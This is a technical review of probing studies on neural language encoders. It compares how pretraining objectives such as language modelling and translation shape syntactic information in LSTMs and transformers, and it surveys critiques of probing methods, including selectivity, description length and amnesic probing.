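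ELMo's four-point lead over CoVe in tagging is much larger than the 0.6-point difference Zhang and Bowman found between the two objectives at five million sentences. ELMo was a bigger network trained on more text, and it built its word vectors from letters, which Belinkov and colleagues had found to help with tagging. Most of its lead probably comes from these differences rather than from the objective.

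The results of Tenney and colleagues suggest the same conclusion. Across their tasks, ELMo averaged 84.4 and CoVe 78.1. On grammatical relations between words, the scores were 93.9 and 83.6. But the context-free word vectors each model started from already differed by just as much on average, with 75.4 for ELMo and 69.1 for CoVe, so context improved both averages by about nine points. CoVe gained more than ELMo on identifying types of phrase and less on grammatical relations. ELMo's overall lead is therefore weak evidence for language modelling, although the equal average gains don't prove that the two objectives are equally good, because a model that starts lower has more room to improve.

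### Later comparisons with the same LSTM

Wang, Hula and colleagues, a group that included Bowman, ran a much larger comparison in *Can You Tell Me How to Get Past Sesame Street?* (2018), which replaced an earlier version titled "Looking for ELMo's Friends". They trained the same BiLSTM on many different tasks and tested it on GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks. Language modelling averaged 70.4 when trained on 30 million sentences and 70.1 when trained on only four million. English-German translation averaged 68.1, and an untrained encoder averaged 68.2.

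GLUE mostly tests things other than syntax, such as sentiment and inference. The task that depends most on grammar is CoLA, in which a model judges whether sentences are acceptable. The language model scored 30.7 on CoLA, compared with 16.9 for the untrained encoder and 16.7 for the translation encoder. CoLA alone accounts for about 1.5 points of the language model's 2.2-point average lead over the untrained encoder. Language modelling was therefore particularly useful where grammar mattered most. The translation encoder beat the language model on only two of the other eight tasks, one on sentence similarity and one on matching questions with answers.

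Kim, Patel and colleagues (2019), in *Probing What Different NLP Tasks Teach Machines about Function Word Comprehension*, also kept the BiLSTM the same and tested seven objectives on words such as "not", "but" and "without". Four of their nine tests were about whether a sentence or sentence boundary was acceptable, and the other five were about what follows from a sentence.

| Training | Average accuracy |
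|---|---|
| Language modelling | 62% |
| Supertagging | 60% |
| Natural language inference | 60% |
| Translation | 58% |
| Skip-thought | 54% |
| None | 54% |

These tests don't require a label for every word, so the language model's lead over translation can't come from language modeling's resemblance to tagging. The language model's lead over supertagging and inference is too small to be reliable, given the variation Kim and colleagues found between untrained encoders. No objective was best on every test. Inference training helped most with negation and conjunctions, while supertagging was best for finding sentence boundaries.

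The language model also had far more training data (30 million sentences, compared with 38,000 for the supertagger), so training on grammatical labels may teach an LSTM more syntax per sentence.

In *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019) removed that difference by training ELMo's architecture on the same newspaper text for 12 objectives, then testing the results with linear probes. Eleven of the objectives used human-made labels, and none was translation. Language modelling had the highest average, 66.5, but two syntactic objectives, supertagging and naming the grammatical relation between two words, came within half a point when the probe could combine all the layers. For predicting the grammatical relation between two words, training on a closely related task, such as supertagging, worked better than language modelling.

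The language model's best single layer in this experiment was layer 0, which has no access to neighbouring words. With so little training text, the model had apparently learned more about individual words than about sentence structure. When Liu and colleagues probed the original ELMo, which was trained on far more text, the first LSTM layer averaged 79.1 instead of 65.9. The main advantage of language modelling may be that unlabelled text is plentiful.

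The untrained ELMo scored very low here, averaging 52.1 at layer 0 and 39.3 at its first LSTM layer. Context from untrained LSTM layers lowered the scores of linear probes, whereas it had raised those of Zhang and Bowman's large MLP probes. The tasks also differ, but this contrast would be expected if much of the accuracy in the 2018 experiment came from the probe itself.

### Does the ranking hold for transformers?

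*A Comparison of Language Modeling and Translation as Multilingual Pretraining Objectives* (2024) provides the clearest evidence against a general advantage for language modelling. Li, Ji and colleagues trained five transformers on the same text in six languages. Two had an encoder and a decoder, with one trained to translate and the other to restore damaged text, which is called denoising. The other three had a single stack of layers, and two of them were language models. The causal model predicted each word from those before it, as GPT models do, and the masked model predicted hidden words from the words on both sides, as BERT does.

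On English part-of-speech tagging, probes scored 92.2% with the translation encoder, 78.9% with the denoising encoder, 69.1% with the causal language model and 37.9% with the masked one. Translation also beat denoising in the other five languages, much as it had beaten autoencoding in LSTMs.

The comparison with the two language models is less convincing. Li and colleagues trained each network only once and probed only the final layer, which in a language model may be specialised for choosing the next or missing word. When they fine-tuned the whole network on tagging, the masked language model and the translation encoder both reached 96.0%. The masked model's low probing score therefore seems to reflect how its last layer encodes the information more than a lasting disadvantage for tagging. Li and colleagues suggest that the best objective depends on the architecture.

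More recent work mostly compares kinds of language modelling and leaves out translation. In *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025), masked models with 210 million parameters averaged 85.1 on sentence classification, and causal ones averaged 82.8. Like the 2018 supertagging results, this favours access to the context on both sides of a word, but sentence classification is not a test of syntax.

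*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) questions the use of masked models to study how children learn syntax, because children learn to produce sentences as well as understand them, and a model that predicts only from earlier words is closer to that. The review also describes hybrids trained on both masked and next-word prediction.

The masked objective also works for LSTMs, without separate forward and backward models. Senay and Salin (2020), in *Masked ELMo*, used it to train an LSTM that beat the original ELMo on GLUE. Zhang and Bowman did not test this objective, so an LSTM may be able to do better than their bidirectional language model.

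A ranking by probes may also differ from a ranking by grammatical behaviour. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) compares syntax probes with BLiMP, a test made of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is acceptable. A language model passes an item if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. The probing results did not explain how well models did on such tests.

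## What does a high probe score prove?

A high score on new inputs proves that a probe can decode a property from the network's vectors. It doesn't prove that the encoder learned to represent the property or that the network uses it, though researchers often want to draw these stronger conclusions. Suppose a probe predicts the tense of the main verb from a translation encoder's vectors with 90% accuracy. The word vectors may have carried the tense before the encoder was trained. Or the encoder may have learned to represent tense, but the decoder may not use it to produce the French translation.

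Early papers were often unclear about which conclusion they drew. Belinkov points out that they used words such as "quality", "readability" and "usability" without defining them.

### Did the probe learn the task itself?

A probe trains on thousands of labelled examples, so it may learn the task on its own instead of revealing what the encoder learned. Hewitt and Liang invented control tasks to measure this. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it keeps in every sentence. For instance, "dog" might count as a preposition throughout the training and test data. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word from its vector and memorise the tag. It can only guess the tags of words that did not occur in training.

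Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it on the first LSTM layer of ELMo.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units, 40% dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

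Replacing the linear probe with the large MLP raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones, so the extra capacity helped almost only with memorising. Dropout, which Adi and colleagues had used to limit memorisation, did not reliably raise selectivity at any rate between 20% and 80%. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy.

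The MLP outperformed a bilinear probe, 92.3% to 89.0%, on the harder task of finding the word that each word depends on. A bilinear probe scores pairs of words with a single table of weights. In the control task, each word always attached to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The MLP reached 93.0% on the control task, so its selectivity was slightly negative. Hewitt and Liang accept that an MLP may be necessary to extract some information about sentence structure, and recommend tuning it for selectivity.

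Selectivity also helps explain the high scores of untrained encoders. Hewitt and Liang put an untrained BiLSTM on top of ELMo's trained word vectors, and a linear probe reached 96.3% on the real tags. On ELMo's second trained layer it reached 96.6%, so training seemed to have added almost nothing. But selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained layer. Probes could identify individual words more easily in the untrained vectors, and may have relied more on word identity there. This fits Zhang and Bowman's suspicion that memorisation explained their untrained LSTM's scores. It does not confirm the suspicion, because a control task measures how much a probe can memorise, and the probe may not have memorised on the real task.

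Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to using selectivity as a measure. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table that stores the tag of every known word and guesses the most common tag for the rest. Favouring high selectivity therefore means favouring probes that are bad at memorising, although knowing a language also involves a lot of memorising.

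Belinkov notes that control tasks are also hard to apply to whole sentences. A word can keep the same random tag each time it appears, but most sentences occur only once, so there is no obvious way to calculate selectivity for the ten tasks of Conneau and colleagues. Three of those tasks do prevent the simplest kind of memorisation, because their training and test sets share no target words.

Another solution is to remove the test items that a probe could have memorised. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, did this for 17 datasets, comparing trained and untrained transformers. On part-of-speech tags from the *Wall Street Journal*, an MLP probe scored about 97% with BERT and 83% with an untrained copy. After they removed every item that exact memorisation would have solved, the scores fell to 84% and 49%, so the trained network's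 lead grew from 14 points to 35. The trained networks also led clearly on most of the other datasets, even with linear probes.

This is good evidence that pretraining teaches BERT something about grammar. It is weaker evidence about LSTMs, because untrained BERT was already far behind pretrained BERT before the filtering, whereas Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM was only about three points behind their best language model on the same kind of task.

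### Could the neighbouring words be enough?

A probe may also predict the answer from the surrounding words, because an encoder mixes information about them into each word's vector. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, repeated Zhang and Bowman's word-identity test on newer encoders. They trained an MLP probe with 64 hidden units to take one word's vector and predict another word, up to three places away, from 8,282 candidates.

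| Word to name | BERT, best layer | ELMo, best layer | ELMo's context-free word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next word | 62.3% | 43.7% | 12.1% |
| Previous word | 51.2% | 43.9% | 11.3% |
| Two places away | 24.2% | 21.5% | 7.6% |
| Three places away | 14.7% | 12.8% | 5.6% |

Kunz and Kuhlmann propose that every probing study try to rule out a "context-only hypothesis", that the probe uses only the identity of the neighbouring words. In "she was running the office", a probe that detects "was" before "running" and "the" after it could classify "running" as a verb with an object. It could learn this rule from its own labelled data, even if the encoder represents no grammar.

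They argue that none of the usual baselines rules this out. Control tasks test only for memorisation, and context-free word vectors contain no information about neighbouring words. An untrained LSTM does preserve that information, but perhaps in a form that is harder for a probe to use than a trained LSTM's.

The hypothesis offers another explanation for the order in which properties appear in a network's layers. In BERT, adjacent words were easiest to identify at layers 2 and 3, and more distant words at layers 5 and 6. Part-of-speech tagging depends mostly on adjacent words, while sentence structure depends on a wider context. Probes for tags might therefore peak earlier than probes for sentence structure simply because of how much context each layer records.

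The simplest form of the hypothesis conflicts with one of Zhang and Bowman's results. Their untrained LSTM preserved the neighbouring words better than any trained encoder, yet the trained encoders mostly led to more accurate tagging. Kunz and Kuhlmann could reply that training compresses the context in a more useful way, but then it is hard to distinguish a very useful compression of the context from a representation of grammar. They describe a continuum between the two, and suggest that researchers speak only of features that make a task easier or harder to learn.

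Their experiments also cast doubt on using very small training sets to separate good vectors from bad ones. With up to 1,024 examples, probes for grammatical relations did better on BERT's context-free word vectors than on layer 6, the best layer when there was more data. For ELMo, they joined each context-free vector to a copy of itself to match the length of vectors from the first LSTM layer. This added no information, but with up to about 2,000 examples the doubled vectors now beat that layer. Zhang and Bowman's comparison is less vulnerable to this problem because their smallest training sets still had roughly 10,000 words, and their trained and untrained LSTMs had vectors of the same size.

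### Should a probe be simple or powerful?

Alain and Bengio chose linear probes partly because a convex loss guarantees the best linear fit. Later researchers defended simple probes by arguing that they find easily accessible information, which other parts of a network could therefore use. Pimentel and colleagues argue instead that researchers should always use the most accurate probe available.

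Their argument starts from the mutual information between the label T and the vector R:

I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R)

Nobody can directly measure H(T|R), the uncertainty that remains once the vector is known, but a probe's average loss in bits, written H_q(T|R), gives an upper limit:

H_q(T|R) = H(T|R) + KL

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It can't be negative, so

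I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T|R)

In a balanced tense task, the entropy of the tense label, H(T), is 1 bit. If a linear probe has an average loss of 0.4 bits, the vectors hold at least 0.6 bits of information about tense. If an MLP has a loss of 0.3 bits, the vectors hold at least 0.7 bits. Both lower bounds are correct, but the MLP's is closer to the true value. On this view, there is no difference between learning the task and extracting the information, and no reason to restrict the probe.

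Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge an awkward consequence of this view. BERT almost certainly gives every word in every sentence a different vector. In principle, one could therefore reconstruct the sentence from its vectors, so they contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. A perfect probe would then reveal facts about English but nothing about BERT. The argument should apply equally to an untrained LSTM, much as it did to Alain and Bengio's random 32-layer network. It does not apply to averaged word vectors, which are identical for two sentences with the same words in a different order.

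For their experiments, Pimentel and colleagues measured how much a word's vector in context adds to a context-free vector for the same word. They call the function c that removes the context a control function, and the difference is the gain:

G = I(T;R) − I(T;c(R))

English part-of-speech tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits. The best probe on multilingual BERT left 0.23 bits of uncertainty and the best probe on fastText vectors left 0.39, so the gain was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total. BERT did better than fastText on these tags in only five of eleven languages. It did better in all eleven at predicting the type of grammatical relation between two words, but by at most 12%.

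In several languages the estimated gain for part of speech was negative, falling to −0.13 bits in Turkish. A true gain can't be negative, because removing context can't add information. So even the best of the 50 probes for each estimate was noticeably imperfect, and gains of this size are hard to trust. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that future work should study how easy information is to extract, but they do not try to define ease of extraction. The control function may not differ much from a control task. According to Belinkov, *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that the two criteria are almost equivalent.

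### Measuring the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offer a way to measure ease of extraction. Imagine that Alice has the vectors and the labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice must send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label a probability of p, that label costs −log₂ p bits. This is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and about 0.15 bits when p is 0.9. But Bob does not have the trained probe, so Alice has to send its weights θ as well. The total description length is

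L = L(θ) − Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ|xᵢ)

where L(θ) is the cost of the weights, xᵢ is a vector and yᵢ is its label. A probe that memorises may predict the labels well, but it needs many precise weights and so has a large L(θ).

Alice can also avoid sending the weights. She sends the first t₁ labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K classes. Alice and Bob then both train the same probe on those labels and use it for the next block, retrain it on everything sent so far, and continue to the end:

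L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their vectors)

Here pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. This "online code" is short when a probe learns quickly from few examples.

For example, suppose a balanced tense task has 400 labels, split into blocks of 100, 100 and 200. The first block takes 100 bits. If tense is easy to extract, the second block might need 0.5 bits per label and the third 0.25, for a total of 100 + 50 + 50 = 200 bits. If tense is hard to extract, they might need 0.9 and 0.8 bits per label, for a total of 100 + 90 + 160 = 350 bits. A probe trained on all 400 labels could still reach the same accuracy in both cases.

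Voita and Titov tested this on ELMo with Hewitt and Liang's control task, using an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units.

| Vectors | Labels | Accuracy | Online code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-free word vectors | Real tags | 93.7% | 173 kilobits |
| Context-free word vectors | Random tags | 96.3% | 302 kilobits |
| First LSTM layer | Real tags | 97.5% | 96 kilobits |
| First LSTM layer | Random tags | 91.9% | 515 kilobits |

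On the context-free vectors, the probe predicted random tags more accurately than real ones, but the random tags needed a much longer code. Of the ten probe designs that Voita and Titov tried on these vectors, eight were more accurate for the random tags, but all ten gave the real tags a shorter code.

They also used a version of the method that removes unnecessary units during training. On the first LSTM layer, the probe for real tags ended up with hidden layers of 55 and 35 units, and the probe for random tags with 272 and 260. So a large MLP doesn't necessarily use all its capacity when the vectors make the task easy.

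Description length also separates trained from untrained encoders better than accuracy does. On another set of part-of-speech tags, probes scored 97.8% on ELMo's first LSTM layer and 95.7% on a version with random weights above the word vectors. The online codes were 192 and 294 kilobits long, compared with 462 for the word vectors alone. The tags were therefore easier to learn from the random layers than from the word vectors, and easiest to learn from the trained layer.

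Ray Choudhury and Kalra doubt that large datasets need this method, because an ordinary classifier already separates the two kinds of encoder once the memorisable items are removed. That may be enough for many purposes, but researchers must know which shortcut to look for before they can filter it out.

### The MLP probes of 2018

If probes should be simple, the linear results that Conneau and colleagues put in an appendix are better evidence than their main MLP scores. Most of their conclusions still hold, because the linear probe recovered most of the same information from their French encoder. Zhang and Bowman's study is harder to defend on this view because their probe had 1,000 hidden units, and Hewitt and Liang found that an MLP with a hidden layer of that size could learn random tags almost as well as real ones.

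If the strongest probe is best, both teams were right to use MLPs, and the 200 hidden units that Conneau and colleagues allowed may have been too few. On this view, the autoencoder's low score on word content is only a lower limit on how much of that information its embedding holds. But the view also weakens the reason for comparing encoders, because if two encoders both preserve the whole sentence, a difference between their scores reflects how close each probe came to the same maximum.

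Description length accounts for the effort a probe needs, which accuracy on the full training set leaves out. Zhang and Bowman came closest to measuring that effort, because they also trained their probes on 10% and 1% of the labels. With 1%, the best language model beat the untrained LSTM by much more than it did with all the labels. An online code would add up the probe's losses as its training set grew, so it would very probably be shorter for the language model than for the untrained LSTM.

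Description length seems the most useful of the three approaches for finding out what an encoder learned. Mutual information can't distinguish a trained encoder from an untrained one that also preserves the sentence, and a linear probe's accuracy doesn't show how many examples the probe needed.

### Do design choices change the ranking?

Eger and colleagues compared seven sentence encoders and found that their ranking often changed with the probe. They measured how well the encoders' scores under one classifier correlated with their scores under another, averaged over nine tasks and all pairs of training sizes. Their result counts against what researchers often say in reply to worries about probes, that only the comparison between encoders matters and that a different probe would rank them the same way.

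| Classifiers compared | Average correlation | Lowest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression and MLP | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Logistic regression and random forest | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Logistic regression and Naive Bayes | 0.20 | −0.06 |

Logistic regression and MLPs, the two kinds of probe at the centre of the dispute, agreed most closely. Naive Bayes agreed with hardly any other probe, but few probing studies rely on it. The averages also understate agreement, because Eger and colleagues counted a correlation as zero unless its p-value was 0.2 or lower. With only seven encoders, any correlation below about 0.55 counts as zero under that rule.

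An MLP probe's random starting weights can reverse a close result. With one seed, Voita and Titov's probe scored 97.48% on ELMo's first LSTM layer and 97.31% on its second. With another seed, the scores were 97.38% and 97.48%. Zhang and Bowman's language model led their translation model by at least 0.4 points at equal amounts of text, so a seed difference of 0.1 or 0.2 points would not normally reverse that ranking, but it is not negligible.

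The choice of measure also affects which layer ranks higher. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, part-of-speech tagging accuracy was slightly higher for ELMo's first layer, but selectivity was more than five points higher for the second. Voita and Titov's description length again ranked the first layer higher, because it needed 96 kilobits against 115 for the second. Selectivity rises when words become harder to identify, even if the tags are no easier to predict. High selectivity is therefore a reason to trust a probe's score, but it is a poor basis for ranking layers.

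### Does the network use what a probe finds?

A probe is trained separately from the network, usually on a different task, so its score does not show whether the network uses the property in its own predictions. Belinkov considers this a main limitation of probing and describes an experiment in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) built training sets where a property had the same value in every example. An example would be an inference dataset with every sentence in the past tense. Tense can't help a network solve such a task, so the network doesn't need to learn it. Probes could still learn to predict properties of this kind from the network's vectors.

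A network can pass on information it was not trained to keep. For example, Conneau and colleagues' untrained BiLSTM-max scored high on the Tense task, mostly because of its word vectors.

To find out whether a network uses a property, researchers have to change the vectors and see how the network's output changes. In 2018, Giulianelli and colleagues took a probe that predicted whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, and used its error signal to adjust a language model's hidden states. The adjustment had little effect on ordinary text, but it improved the model's predictions on sentences designed to test subject-verb agreement, so in this case the probe had found something the model used.

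Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) removed information instead, in a method they called amnesic probing. It works as follows.

1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Remove from every vector the part that lies along the probe's weights.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until linear probes no longer find the property.
4. Put the changed vectors back into the network and measure how well it now does its own task.

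For a vector x and a probe with the weights w, the second step is

x′ = x − ((w·x)/(w·w)) w

In the toy example with two features, the probe predicted "past" whenever the first feature was larger than the second, which corresponds to w = (1, −1). For x = (2, −1), w·x is 3 and w·w is 2, so x′ = (2, −1) − 1.5 × (1, −1) = (0.5, 0.5). The two features are now equal, as they will be for every other sentence, so the probe can no longer predict the tense.

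Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from a language model. According to Belinkov, they found that removing a property with a high probing score did not necessarily cause a large drop in the model's performance. This is compatible with the agreement experiment, which concerned a single property. Together, the two results suggest that some decodable properties affect a network's performance and others don't, and that the probe's score alone is not enough to distinguish them.

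Belinkov also cites a more encouraging result by Lovering and others (2021). The easier a property was to extract, as measured by description length, the more a model's predictions tended to be consistent with it. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that ease of extraction is a better guide than probe accuracy to whether a model uses a property.

### Can a probe remove the right property?

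Amnesic probing assumes that the probe's weights capture only the intended property. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this assumption can fail even under ideal conditions, when the property has its own features and those features alone would allow perfect accuracy.

Kumar and colleagues give an example with one feature for a person's gender and one for their profession. Suppose the two points closest to the boundary are (1, 1) for one gender and (−1, −1) for the other, with the gender feature first. A probe that uses only the gender feature separates them, with each point at a distance of 1 from the boundary. A probe that weights both features equally puts each point at a distance of √2, or about 1.41. They assume a probe that maximises this distance, as one trained with logistic loss eventually does on separable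 data. Such a probe therefore also uses profession, although this doesn't improve its accuracy.

Removing this probe's direction then damages the wrong feature. The point (3, 1) becomes (1, −1), which reverses the sign of its profession feature. A network that had based its answer only on profession would now give the opposite answer because of the person's gender.

Kumar and colleagues also tested removal on real text. They trained one network to detect whether one sentence contradicts another, then removed information about whether negation words such as "no" and "never" were present. This property was constant in the training data, so negation could not help the network detect contradictions, and removing it should have left accuracy unchanged. Yet repeated removal reduced the network to random guessing when negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the removal, though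 not when they were uncorrelated. In the correlated cases, a researcher using amnesic probing would wrongly conclude that the network had relied on negation.

The error goes mainly in one direction, because removing too much makes a property look more important than it is. It therefore casts more doubt on findings that removal does great harm than on the finding that some decodable properties can be removed with little harm. A small drop in performance can also mislead, because linear removal leaves behind anything encoded non-linearly. If the tense depends on whether two features have the same sign, linear methods can neither find nor remove it, but the network's later layers might still use it.

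As a safer test, Kumar and colleagues suggest looking at the examples in which the usual correlation breaks. Their spuriousness score compares a classifier's accuracy on these examples with that of a clean classifier, which trained on data where the correlated property never varies:

ψ = |1 − Acc(classifier)/Acc(clean classifier)|

The spuriousness score also works for probes, and Conneau and colleagues' Tense task shows why it would be useful. A probe that had learned to identify only the most common tense in each sentence would be right about 95% of the time. But it would misclassify every sentence whose main verb has a different tense, so its spuriousness score would be 1.
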